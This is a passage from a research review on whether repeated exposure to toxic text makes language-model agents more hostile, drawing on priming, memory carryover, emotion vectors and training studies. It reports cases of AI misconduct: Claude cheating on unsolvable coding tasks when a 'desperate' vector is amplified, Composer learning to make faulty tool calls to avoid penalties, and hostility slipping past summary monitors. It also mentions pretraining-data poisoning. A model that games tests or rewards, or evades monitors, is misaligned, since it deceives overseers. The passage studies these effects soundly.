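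Another possibility is a contrast effect, in which a mild insult looks harmless beside vicious ones. Temkit cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues on judging whether documents are relevant to a search, where good documents early on led to stricter judgments of later ones. By analogy, a run of vicious comments could raise the threshold for calling later comments toxic, but the experiment did not involve toxicity.

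Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested a related prevalence effect, a change in judgement that depends on how common harmful items are. They gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were harmful. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 50%, the models found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences, but at 50% they also mislabelled more of the harmless ones. Both changes suggest that models call sentences harmful more readily when the list contains many harmful ones, which is the opposite of numbing.

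Two other results from this study resemble numbness but are not good evidence of it. The models missed more harmful sentences in a list than when they judged each sentence alone. Adding *harmless* sentences to a list also made them miss more, so the list's length and the smaller share of harmful sentences are likelier causes. Llama 3 also detected harmful sentences best in the first third of a list and worst in the last third. Earlier exposure to harmful text cannot explain this, because each list in that comparison had all its harmful sentences in one part, so those in the last third came after a long run of harmless text.

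The study is a limited test of numbing because each model read the entire list before giving a single answer. The study did not measure how the models judged new sentences afterwards. The three models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters each, and already dated.

Yue compared how language models and human raters judged news comments. Showing the comment that a reply answered weakened the link between toxic comments and toxic replies for all seven models and strengthened it for human raters, for whom the risk ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36. A reply may seem milder to a model when it follows a toxic comment. But the link would also weaken if the models became stricter about replies to harmless comments, and seeing one preceding comment is far from repeated exposure.

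## How does toxic text earlier in a context change the next reply?

Because a model's weights stay fixed, hostile posts can affect its next reply only as text in its context.

### One word at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an agent's context again holds twenty hostile posts, followed by the question of whether bread needs a hot oven. To produce the first token of the reply, the model turns each token in the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. In each layer, attention compares the current position with earlier ones and brings in information from those that seem most relevant. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one and adds it to the context, and the model repeats the calculation for the next token.

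The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

Suppose the hostile posts raise the chance that the reply opens with "Obviously" from 1% to 3%. A sneer is more likely to follow "Obviously" than "Yes", so a small change in the probability of the first word can change the rest of the reply.

Part of the effect is plain repetition. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that models give a higher probability to tokens that have already appeared in the context, even when those tokens were chosen at random. The effect was larger when the earlier text was a false statement resembling the question. The models were GPT-2 XL and four versions of Llama, all small and now old. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the change as

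Δ = log P(w | c, q) − log P(w | q)

where *q* is the question, *c* is the earlier text and *w* is a token that appears in *c*. If Δ is 0.7, the earlier text has about doubled the token's probability. Twenty posts containing the word "idiot" should therefore make "idiot" more likely in the reply, even if the reply uses it only to object.

In 2020, researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web, to measure how toxic text affects what a model writes next. GPT-2 and similar models wrote toxic continuations more often when the beginning was toxic, though harmless beginnings sometimes led to toxic text too. Those models only continued the text they were given, so they are a poor guide to current assistants, which developers train to stay civil.

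### Hostile messages as evidence

Language models learn from text as varied as recipes, court judgments and online arguments. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the context what kind of text this is, who is speaking and what tone to expect. In-context learning means picking up such a pattern from the context without any change to the model's weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes it as Bayesian inference, in which each new example changes how likely each possibility is.

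Here is an invented example. Suppose online threads are either heated or ordinary. In heated threads 40% of messages are hostile, and in ordinary ones 10% are, so each hostile message is four times as likely to come from a heated thread. If the odds that a thread is heated start at 1 to 20, then after *n* hostile messages they are

odds = 4ⁿ / 20

and the chance that the next message is hostile is

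p = 0.10 + 0.30 × P(heated)

| Hostile messages read | Chance that the thread is heated | Chance that the next message is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 11% |
| 1 | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 44% | 23% |
| 3 | 76% | 33% |
| 4 | 93% | 38% |
| 5 | 98% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% |

The third toxic message adds almost 10 percentage points to the risk of a toxic reply, and the fifth adds fewer than 2. By then the thread is almost certainly heated, so more insults provide little new information. The risk stops rising at 40% because most messages are civil even in a heated thread.

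Models seem to learn less from each additional example than this formula assumes. Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow with N^(1−α), where *N* is the number of examples and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, sixteen hostile messages count as four. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar formula, with a ceiling on the final level, for a harmless task, learning the structure of a network from examples. In both, behaviour can change slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off.

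Calm messages are also evidence about the kind of thread. In the example, 60% of messages in heated threads are calm, compared with 90% in ordinary ones, so each calm message multiplies the odds that the thread is heated by two-thirds. Between three and four calm messages cancel one hostile message, and about 17 cancel five. Enough calm messages could therefore offset the hostile ones even while those remain in the context.

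Coin flips are a simple test of whether models update in this way. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that after seeing enough flips of a biased coin, models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and that most of their errors came from poor starting assumptions. The flips also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. Hostile examples might likewise outweigh an instruction to be polite, but developers train models to avoid insults, and no similar training discourages them from predicting heads.

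In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw up to 100 flips, one per turn. After *h* heads in *t* flips, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads is

(1 + h) / (2 + t)

or 75% after eight heads in ten. The models usually moved in the right direction, but smaller ones stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often became too confident. A model of the second kind could go past the 40% in the table and write hostile replies more often than the people in the thread do.

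This account only requires the model to treat insults as a sign that hostile replies are normal in that context, not to become less sensitive to them. The closest explanation from the human research is that people imitate what they perceive as the norm.

### Does priming build up?

Linguists have studied the effect of repeated examples on grammar, using non-hostile sentences. In structural priming, reading "The teacher gave a book to the pupil" makes "The chef sent a cake to the guest" more likely than "The chef sent the guest a cake". *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) put one to five sentences with the same structure before a test sentence, and the priming effect grew with each added sentence. The baseline was always a single sentence with the other structure, so the longer contexts differed from it in length as well as repetition. Still, the result suggests that accumulated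 examples can have an effect even when none of them mentions the same people or events.

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) adds that priming in models is stronger for recent sentences and for sentences with similar words. The recency effect helps tell explanations apart. If the agent in the heated-thread example is only counting evidence, twenty insults followed by twenty friendly posts have the same effect as the reverse. If it is more hostile when the insults come last, something else must also be affecting its replies, possibly priming or an inference that the mood of the thread has changed.

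*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) relates in-context learning to psychologists' two main explanations of structural priming in people. One is that a structure stays active for a short time after someone uses it. The other is that people learn from prediction errors, so an unexpected structure has a larger effect than an expected one. Language models also show this pattern. If it extends to tone, one insult should change an agent's next reply more on a polite cookery forum than on a forum where everybody is rude.

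Most of this evidence concerns the probability a model assigns to sentences that researchers supply. An agent writes its own replies, and *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) notes that it is less clear how much priming changes text that models write themselves.

### Changes in opinions and actions

Text that accumulates in the context can also change a model's answers on moral and political questions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after having them debate, listen to persuasion, read or do research. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, 24.4%.

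Reading political texts of up to 80,000 words had smaller effects, but nobody was trying to persuade the models. The share of changed answers ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. Some answers might have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice, but random variation would not explain why the models' stated views moved toward the politics of what they had read.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a particular tool implied an opinion. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated views changed early and then mostly settled, while tool choices kept changing. Asking an agent what it thinks of insults might therefore miss a later change in how it replies to them.

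Geng and colleagues gave Grok 4 only the sentences from conservative texts that were most relevant to each question. Ten sentences changed 77% of its answers and fifty changed 90%, the same as the full text. Two hundred sentences had no more effect than fifty. But hiding the 200 most relevant sentences in the full text didn't reduce the effect, so the general slant of the remaining text was apparently enough to change the answers.

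These experiments support the idea that models adapt to accumulated text, but the findings may not apply to insults, which usually don't contain arguments as a political book does. Geng and colleagues measured the change immediately afterwards, so their results do not show how long it lasts.

### The model's own earlier replies

An agent that answers hostile posts has both other people's text and its own earlier replies in its context. Insults from either source are evidence about the conversation, but the agent's own insults are also evidence about the character whose next line the model has to write.

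Suppose the odds that this character is hostile start at 1 to 20. An insult from a stranger might double them, since hostile people get into more arguments, raising the chance that the character is hostile from 5% to 9%. An insult from the character itself might multiply the odds by ten, raising the chance to 33%. Polite replies from the character lower the odds. If an agent has answered ten insults calmly, its context contains ten examples of the character staying calm when insulted, as well as the insults themselves.

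Two agents with identical feeds, and so the same cumulative exposure, could therefore come to differ in how often they write insults. If one writes an insult early on, it becomes more likely to write another, while the other agent's calm replies make it less likely to write one.

Developers train an assistant to play a particular character, but they cannot specify everything about it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that the model has to fill in the rest from patterns in its training data. It also cites an experiment in which two copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other and drifted noticeably from their assigned personalities within eight rounds.

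In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined how much models rely on their earlier replies. They had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Another model judged that 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies (14.3%) wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply, such as a false fact, a piece of code or a plan that the user had asked to change.

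The researchers then replaced all the earlier assistant replies in 96 of these cases with unrelated text of the same length. The errors disappeared in every case, so a long context was not enough to cause them. This is not very surprising, because a model can't carry over a false fact that has been removed. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it had written neither that text nor the original replies. The text's position in the conversation was apparently enough for the model to treat it as its own.

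*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measured frustration, which is closer to hostility. Models attempted number puzzles that had no solution, and every answer received a neutral rejection such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the average rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth. Its replies became self-critical and sometimes incoherent.

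The rejections did not get harsher, unlike the messages in the experiment by Guey and colleagues, so increasing severity cannot explain the rise. But failed attempts and the model's own frustrated replies were also accumulating, and either could have caused it.

The level of frustration in models' replies depended heavily on training. Over 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma reached a frustration score of at least 5, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Before assistant training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continued the same text with broadly similar levels of frustration. Assistant training raised the level for Gemma and lowered it for the other two. In Bayesian terms, training can give a hostile or distressed character such a low prior probability that the same evidence barely affects the reply.

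A further test isolated the effect of the model's own words. Soligo and colleagues retrained Gemma to stay calm, which cut the share of very frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. But when they gave the retrained model the beginning of an extremely frustrated reply to complete, 38% of its continuations were very frustrated. No model they tested consistently recovered from such a beginning.

That text was part of the current reply, where its influence is probably strongest, and it expressed distress rather than aggression. To test toxicity, researchers could make two copies of an agent's context with the same insults from strangers, and change only the agent's own earlier replies, making them hostile in one copy and polite in the other. If the agent's later replies differed, the strangers' insults could not explain the difference.

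### Measuring a shift towards malice

Researchers can also look for a change inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which measure traits such as malice from a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training methods, explains how they work. Researchers describe a trait in ordinary language and have the model write some replies that show the trait and others that don't. They then average its internal activity in each group and subtract:

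v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

The result is a vector, a direction in the model's internal activity. How far the activity lies along it at a given moment indicates how strongly the trait is present. Adding the vector to the activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Researchers could take this malice reading just before each of an agent's replies to see whether it rises as hostile posts accumulate. They would have to take it at the same point every time, because a high reading in the middle of an insult might mean only that the model has detected the writer's malice.

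*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied a related measure to three open models in conversations of up to 15 turns. The measure is an axis that runs from the usual helpful assistant to very different characters. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI.

In *The Assistant Axis*, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The paper concludes that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. If malice behaves in the same way, twenty hostile posts should have little effect on the reply to a friendly question that follows them. But a message in the middle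 of a conversation usually continues the same subject, so some of the influence attributed to the latest message may come from earlier ones. Giving models the same final message after different histories would separate the two influences.

### Do emotion representations persist or fade?

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion patterns of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, including "angry", "hostile" and "insulted". They then calculated a vector for each emotion from the model's activity on these stories. The vectors measure how the model represents an emotion, and the researchers stress that the vectors are not evidence that the model feels anything.

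These vectors mostly track the current passage. In eight test conversations, the emotions active at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those active just before the model replied (0.11). The vector for "loving" rose before the reply in all eight, including one in which the user complained that an answer had been useless. The emotions active just before the reply correlated strongly with the reply's emotional tone (0.87). A model can therefore represent hostility strongly while processing an insult and still not give a hostile answer.

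Earlier text can affect how a model processes later text. In one test, users wrote that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described the same anniversary party in identical words. The model's later layers continued to differ between the two versions during the description, and the difference was clear again just before the reply. In another test, the emotion associated with a character became active again when the text referred back to that character.

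Sofroniew and colleagues looked for lasting emotional states in a language model, like the sadness a person still feels when reading a cheerful sentence after terrible news, but found no convincing evidence of them. A detector trained to recognise a speaker's underlying emotion worked well on their test conversations, but the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers think the model may instead use attention to retrieve earlier emotions when they become relevant. If so, an earlier insult could influence a reply without having kept the model in a hostile state.

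The vectors also affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the "angry" or "desperate" vector, the model's replies to users became harsher. In programming tasks with no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its writing. A toxicity classifier that reads only an agent's replies could miss this kind of internal change.

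The main experiments do not test whether these representations weaken when the same stimulus is repeated. The closest evidence is a single programming session in which the "desperate" representation became more active with each failed attempt, then less active once the model found a way to cheat. The rise is the opposite of habituation, but each failure also made the model's situation worse.

Researchers could test desensitisation and priming directly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate representations of the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. They could show it the same insult after none, five or fifty others, adding harmless text to keep the context length constant. Desensitisation should weaken the model's representation of the other speaker's hostility while it reads the insult, and priming should strengthen the representation of anger on its own side just before it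 replies.

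## Can the effect of exposure outlast a conversation?

An effect of exposure can outlast a conversation only if it is stored in persistent memory or in the model's weights. If an agent reads twenty hostile posts and its software then opens a new conversation without carrying anything over, the agent retains nothing from them. It may read the posts again if it returns to the same thread, but that would be new exposure.

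### What agents carry over

OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, part of the documentation for a program that runs personal agents, describes memory as ordinary text files. The model remembers only what the agent has written to disk, and "there is no hidden state". At the start of a session, OpenClaw loads a file of long-term facts and, if there is one, a file about the user's preferences. When the user resets the conversation, it also loads the daily notes from today and yesterday. If the agent wrote about hostile messages in that day's notes, a reset later that day therefore won't remove their effect.

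An agent can have something like recovery through rest. People who had watched sexually violent films regained their sympathy for victims within five days. An agent's daily note is no longer loaded automatically after two days, even if nobody deletes it, but a remark in the long-term file is loaded in every session, so how quickly the agent recovers depends on which file it wrote in.

Chat assistants also save memories. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, ChatGPT may extract them after each turn and Claude at the end of a session. In the simplest setup, the software puts all the saved memories in the context before the user's next question.

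### Two hundred discussions, each run twice

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* tests whether hostility can pass through a summary. The researchers simulated Reddit-style discussions between agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each discussion began with a real politics-forum post that scored below 0.5 on Detoxify. They ran each discussion twice, and instructed the first agent that replied to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The later agents had the same neutral instructions and random settings in both runs. With 200 such pairs, a consistent difference in the later replies must come from the first agent's behaviour.

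In the main test, each message answered the one before it. Later agents read only the message they were answering and a running summary of under 80 words, which the same model updated after every message. The model was instructed to capture the key points "and tone of the discussion", so the summary was supposed to preserve some of the hostility.

The researchers used two main measures. The paired effect is

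average toxicity of later replies in the hostile run − the same average in the neutral run

It leaves out the first agent's own messages, which are toxic by design. The sub-threshold propagation gap, or hidden gap for short, is the same kind of comparison, limited to replies written after a summary that scored below a threshold, usually 0.5. It is meant to capture influence that a monitor checking the summaries would miss.

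Suppose a discussion has three later replies, which all score 0.01 in the neutral run. The table gives invented scores for the hostile run.

| Later reply | Toxicity of the summary the agent read | Toxicity of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The three replies average 0.32, so the paired effect is 0.31. The hidden gap leaves out reply 1, because a monitor would have caught its summary. The other two replies average 0.13, so the hidden gap is 0.12.

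In the real experiment, no summary scored as high as 0.5. Summaries averaged 0.085 in the hostile runs and 0.0007 in the neutral ones, but later replies averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one, a hidden gap of 0.140. The paired effect was 0.168 (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.226). The researchers call this memory laundering, because the summary drops the insults but keeps the sense of a fight between two sides.

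### How much of this comes from the summary?

The agents in the main test also read the message they were answering, which for some was the hostile message itself. Other versions of the experiment varied what the later agents could read.

| What later agents read | Paired effect | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|
| The whole discussion | 0.268 | – |
| Only the message they were answering | 0.166 | – |
| That message and the summary | 0.168 | 0.140 |
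| Only the summary | 0.012 | 0.097 |

Adding a summary to the message raised the paired effect by only 0.002. Reading hostile messages directly could therefore account for almost all of the average shift in the main test, without any contribution from memory.

The summary-only condition is a better test of memory, but its two results are hard to reconcile. Every summary scored below the threshold, so the hidden gap had no replies to exclude and should be close to the paired effect. But it is eight times as large, and the paper does not explain why. The most toxic 5% of replies in this condition scored at least 0.68, which alone would bring the average to about 0.034 (0.05 × 0.68). A paired effect of 0.012 would therefore require the neutral runs to be far more toxic than in the other conditions. The figures may cover different sets of replies. Harmless-looking summaries do seem to carry some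 hostility, but the amount could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

The result also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the paired effect was 0.130, but the hidden gap was only 0.015 (standard error 0.008), which is barely distinguishable from zero. Both models are old, and newer ones may write different summaries or react to them differently.

### Cleaning messages before summarising them

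A toxicity filter can remove only what it detects, so it may miss hostility that a summariser has reworded in neutral language. For example, an agent might write "Only an idiot would trust these people", which a filter scores at 0.9. If the filter runs before the summariser, the insult never reaches the summary. If the summariser runs first, it may write "One participant strongly distrusts the other side", which scores close to zero. A filter applied to that summary would let it through, and later agents would still receive the information that there is a quarrel.

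The results for GPT-4o mini fit this explanation. Rewriting toxic summaries cut the paired effect from 0.168 to 0.024 but left a hidden gap of 0.086. Rewriting toxic messages before they entered the discussion or the summary cut the paired effect to 0.007 and the hidden gap to 0.0006. Replacing those messages with a placeholder worked equally well.

However, the comparison does not isolate the timing, because cleaning the messages, unlike cleaning the summaries, also changed what the next agent read directly. In another condition, the software kept toxic messages out of the summary altogether. This also happened before summarising, yet the hidden gap was still 0.103. It is also unclear how rewriting the summaries had so much effect, since the software rewrote only summaries above 0.5 and the runs without cleaning had none. A better test would show later agents only the summary and vary whether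 the cleaning came before or after summarising.

On Llama, replacing toxic messages with a placeholder before the software stored them barely changed the paired effect (0.061) or the hidden gap (0.014) compared with no filter. Rewriting both messages and summaries reduced these figures to 0.011 and 0.001.

The researchers also retrained Llama with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. They gave Llama the context from a hostile run and trained it to favour the reply from the matching neutral run. Retraining alone roughly halved the paired effect. Retraining combined with cleaning both messages and summaries reduced the effect to 0.006, the lowest figure for Llama.

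### One hostile message or several

In some versions of the experiment, the hostile agent wrote several replies instead of one. Later agents could read the whole discussion. The table shows the paired effect.

| Shape of the discussion | One hostile message | Several hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, with several replies to each message | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| Tree with links between its branches | 0.034 | 0.155 |
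| Shallow tree with more replies to each message | 0.025 | 0.060 |

This is the closest thing to a controlled dose test of toxic exposure in agents. Here the researchers set the number of hostile messages, whereas on Chirper.ai, agents that met more toxic posts also differed in persona and activity. The paired effect was two to five times as large with several hostile messages, but the estimates are imprecise. For the ordinary tree, the 95% confidence intervals (0.013 to 0.220 and 0.087 to 0.388) overlap.

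The increase could come from accumulated exposure or from agents reacting only to nearby text. When a discussion contains more hostile messages, more of the later agents reply directly to one, and the latest insult is usually closer to the reply. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the last few messages identical and varying how many hostile ones came before them. They would also need to test more than two levels of exposure to find out whether the tenth insult adds as much as the second.

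### From one conversation to the next

The experiment covered only single discussions, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts into a new one. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this for a different fault, sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. They ran sixteen models on OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes-Agent. In a five-turn chat, a user pressed a claim, for example that throwing away belongings is never right. The software then wiped the conversation and opened a new one with three neutral questions. The claim could reach the new conversation only through notes that the agent had chosen to write.

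Averaged over four ways of scoring the answers, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not. The note may not account for the whole difference, because an agent inclined to accept a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it unprompted. Tests on one model, MiniMax-M3, give better evidence that notes matter. A strong instruction not to save the claim lowered the failure rate to that of runs with no saved note. Editing the note after the agent wrote it also helped more than correcting the agent in conversation, though the reduction was modest, from 36.3% to 30.3% on Hermes-Agent.

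In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. Saved claims also raised the failure rate for answers in unrelated areas by about 20 percentage points. The tests did not involve insults, but if the same happens with hostility, an agent that three people have insulted might write "users here are hostile", read this as a fact the next day and apply it to the users of a friendly cookery forum.

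Newer models failed much less often. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol, which also saved the claim far less often. Mao and colleagues found that a saved note still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate.

Memory can also change an agent suddenly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes agents that stored their past experiences and used them in later tasks. In a simulated service job, one agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The paper suggests that particular incidents can trigger such a change. If toxic exposure works this way, cumulative exposure will predict later toxicity poorly, because one badly worded note in memory could affect the agent more than a hundred insults it never recorded.

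### Training on toxic text

Toxic text can change a model's weights only if somebody trains the model on it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from scratch. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, up to 25% of the total. They then had the models continue sentences from ToxiGen and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 41.4 with no 4chan posts to 49.5 with 10%. On RealToxicityPrompts, it rose from 31.2 to 46.1.

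The models trained on more toxic text were also better at recognising toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also reports that removing toxic text from the training data made a model less likely to write toxic text and less able to identify it. In these models at least, learning to write abuse did not weaken the ability to detect it. This does not look like evaluative desensitisation, although recognising abuse is not the same as objecting to it.

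The toxicity was also easier to suppress in models that had seen more of it. Li and colleagues used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. With weak steering, the ToxiGen score was 16.3 for the model with 10% 4chan posts and 36.3 for the model with none. They suggest that a model that has seen many toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so an intervention can target it with fewer side effects. The advantage of steering shrank when the share of 4chan posts exceeded 10%. Steering also doesn't change the weights, so the toxicity would return if the developer switched steering off.

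DPO, which changes the weights, lowered the score from 49.5 to 27.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan posts. The model trained on clean text alone scored 38.9 after DPO. On this test, later training more than offset the effect of the toxic text. The models had only a billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

Other methods try to prevent models from learning toxicity during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which words in the training data contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence. The resulting models were up to 10 times less toxic than untreated ones, and up to 3 times less toxic than models treated with methods such as DPO. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on detoxified text used far fewer toxic words in their replies, which also became shorter.

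### Can more training undo the damage?

The best-known study of lasting harm from social media text is less optimistic, but it concerns junk rather than abuse. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four small models on Twitter posts. Their main comparison was between short, very popular posts, which they counted as junk, and long posts that nobody had liked, shared or answered, which served as the control. Each set contained only about 1.2 million tokens. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B; a higher risk score means that the model followed harmful instructions more readily.

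| Training material | Science questions answered correctly | Risk score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No Twitter posts | 77.2% | 61.4 |
| Control posts only | 72.1% | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2% | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3% | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1% | 90.6 |
| Junk only | 57.2% | 88.8 |

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of junk rose, but the risk score jumped between 20% and 50% junk and then levelled off. On a personality test, the model's psychopathy score was 2.2 without Twitter posts, 39.7 after the control posts and 75.7 after junk alone.

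The control results show that further training of any kind caused some of the harm. This was clearest in a second comparison, where junk meant sensational or superficial posts. Training on the control posts raised the risk score from 61.4 to 83.8, and training on junk raised it to 84.4. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes something similar in GPT-4o, which became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless text written by people. A study of toxic training data needs a control model trained on the same amount of civil text, because comparing the toxic-trained model with the original would exaggerate the effect of the toxicity.

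Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model by training it on up to 50,000 examples of following instructions. The most successful repairs reduced its shortfall against the original model from 20 percentage points to 17.3 on science questions, and from about 27 to 17.4 on harmful instructions. Further training on clean web text helped less. The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. However, they deliberately used general-purpose material, so training aimed at the specific faults might have worked better.

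Other damage is easier to undo. *Persona Features* finds that light retraining reversed the broad misalignment that models developed after training on bad code or bad advice, though it limits this conclusion to that type of misalignment. Whether a change in the weights lasts seems to depend on what the model learned and how developers try to correct it, so the persistence of "brain rot" is not good evidence that hostility learned from insults would persist too.

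### Which agents learn from what they meet?

Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the classic example of a chatbot corrupted by its users. Ingram (2016), in Fortune, described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning and reported that it was soon posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft explained that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The company took Tay offline within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised for the offensive tweets.

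The Tay incident is weak evidence that hostile messages can change a model's weights within a day. A bot can also post hostile messages by repeating what users write or by storing their phrases for later, and Microsoft's explanation does not establish whether Tay did either of these or was retrained. Users also attacked Tay deliberately, so the incident is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary exposure to rude people.

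Agents that run on OpenClaw or Hermes-Agent learn by writing notes and reusable instructions. Hermes-Agent also has a background process that revises its memory, but none of this changes the model's weights. An operator can read the notes and delete a harmful one, which is much easier than finding and removing a harmful change in the weights.

At least one widely available agent learns from its users through changes to its weights. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor, a programming software company, trains its coding model, Composer. The company collects users' reactions to the model's work, converts them into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It tests each new version before release, and can release one as often as every five hours.

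An angry reply from a user would probably count against whatever Composer had just done, so this kind of training should teach the model to avoid provoking such replies, not to imitate them. In one comparison, the new training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But at one stage Composer also learned to make faulty tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company was discarding cases with faulty calls instead of penalising them. A model trained on replies from abusive users might similarly learn to placate those users or avoid difficult work, and all other users would then get the same model.

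Toxic posts can also reach weights more slowly, through the web text that developers collect to train later models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers could use public comment sections to insert harmful material into this text, although developers' filters affect how much gets through. Abuse that agents post on an open site could enter training data the same way. It would then influence every agent built on the new model, including those that had never encountered a toxic post after deployment, so comparing exposed and unexposed agents running on that model would not detect the effect.

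## Which human mechanisms carry over to language-model agents?

A human mechanism carries over to an agent only if something in the agent does the same job. A similar change in behaviour is weaker evidence, because several mechanisms can produce it. The table lists seven mechanisms from the human research and the closest counterpart to each in an agent.

| Mechanism | What it requires in people | Nearest counterpart in an agent |
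|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A response that weakens with repetition and recovers with rest | A response that weakens as similar messages fill the context |
| Dulled emotion and arousal | An emotional or bodily reaction that weakens | A weaker internal representation of hostility or anger |
| Priming | Hostile ideas that come to mind more easily for a while | Hostile wording that is more probable while hostile text is in the context |
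| Hostile attribution | A tendency to interpret unclear acts as deliberate harm | Hostile interpretations of ambiguous messages |
| Learned scripts | Sequences of behaviour that people rehearse for years | Patterns in the weights, or instructions that the agent saves |
| Norm imitation | A belief about what others find acceptable | An inference from the context about how people write there |
| Retaliation | A provocation, and a wish to hurt its source | Harsher replies to the account that sent the insult |

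### Habituation and dulled emotion

Habituation needs a record of past exposure that fades during rest. An ordinary language model has no such record, but a designer can add one. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent with a separate emotional state, which software updates at each turn from its previous value. The state recovered after an adversarial disturbance. A control version that calculated emotion afresh at every turn showed no lingering after-effect, so it had nothing to recover from.

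*Sentipolis* (2026), a system for simulating societies of agents, also addresses the usual lack of emotional carryover between encounters, which it calls "emotional amnesia", by adding an emotional record with a fast and a slow component. Agents like these could show something close to habituation, but only because the necessary dynamics were programmed in. There is no good evidence that unmodified agents habituate to insults.

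Dulled emotion is harder to rule out. An agent has no heart rate that could fall, but its representations of emotion could weaken. Emotional text does affect models. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) reports that anxiety-inducing scenarios made several older models answer a questionnaire more anxiously, and that stronger scenarios led to more biased answers. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are arranged much as people arrange emotions. One main dimension correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (0.81), and another with ratings of arousal (0.66).

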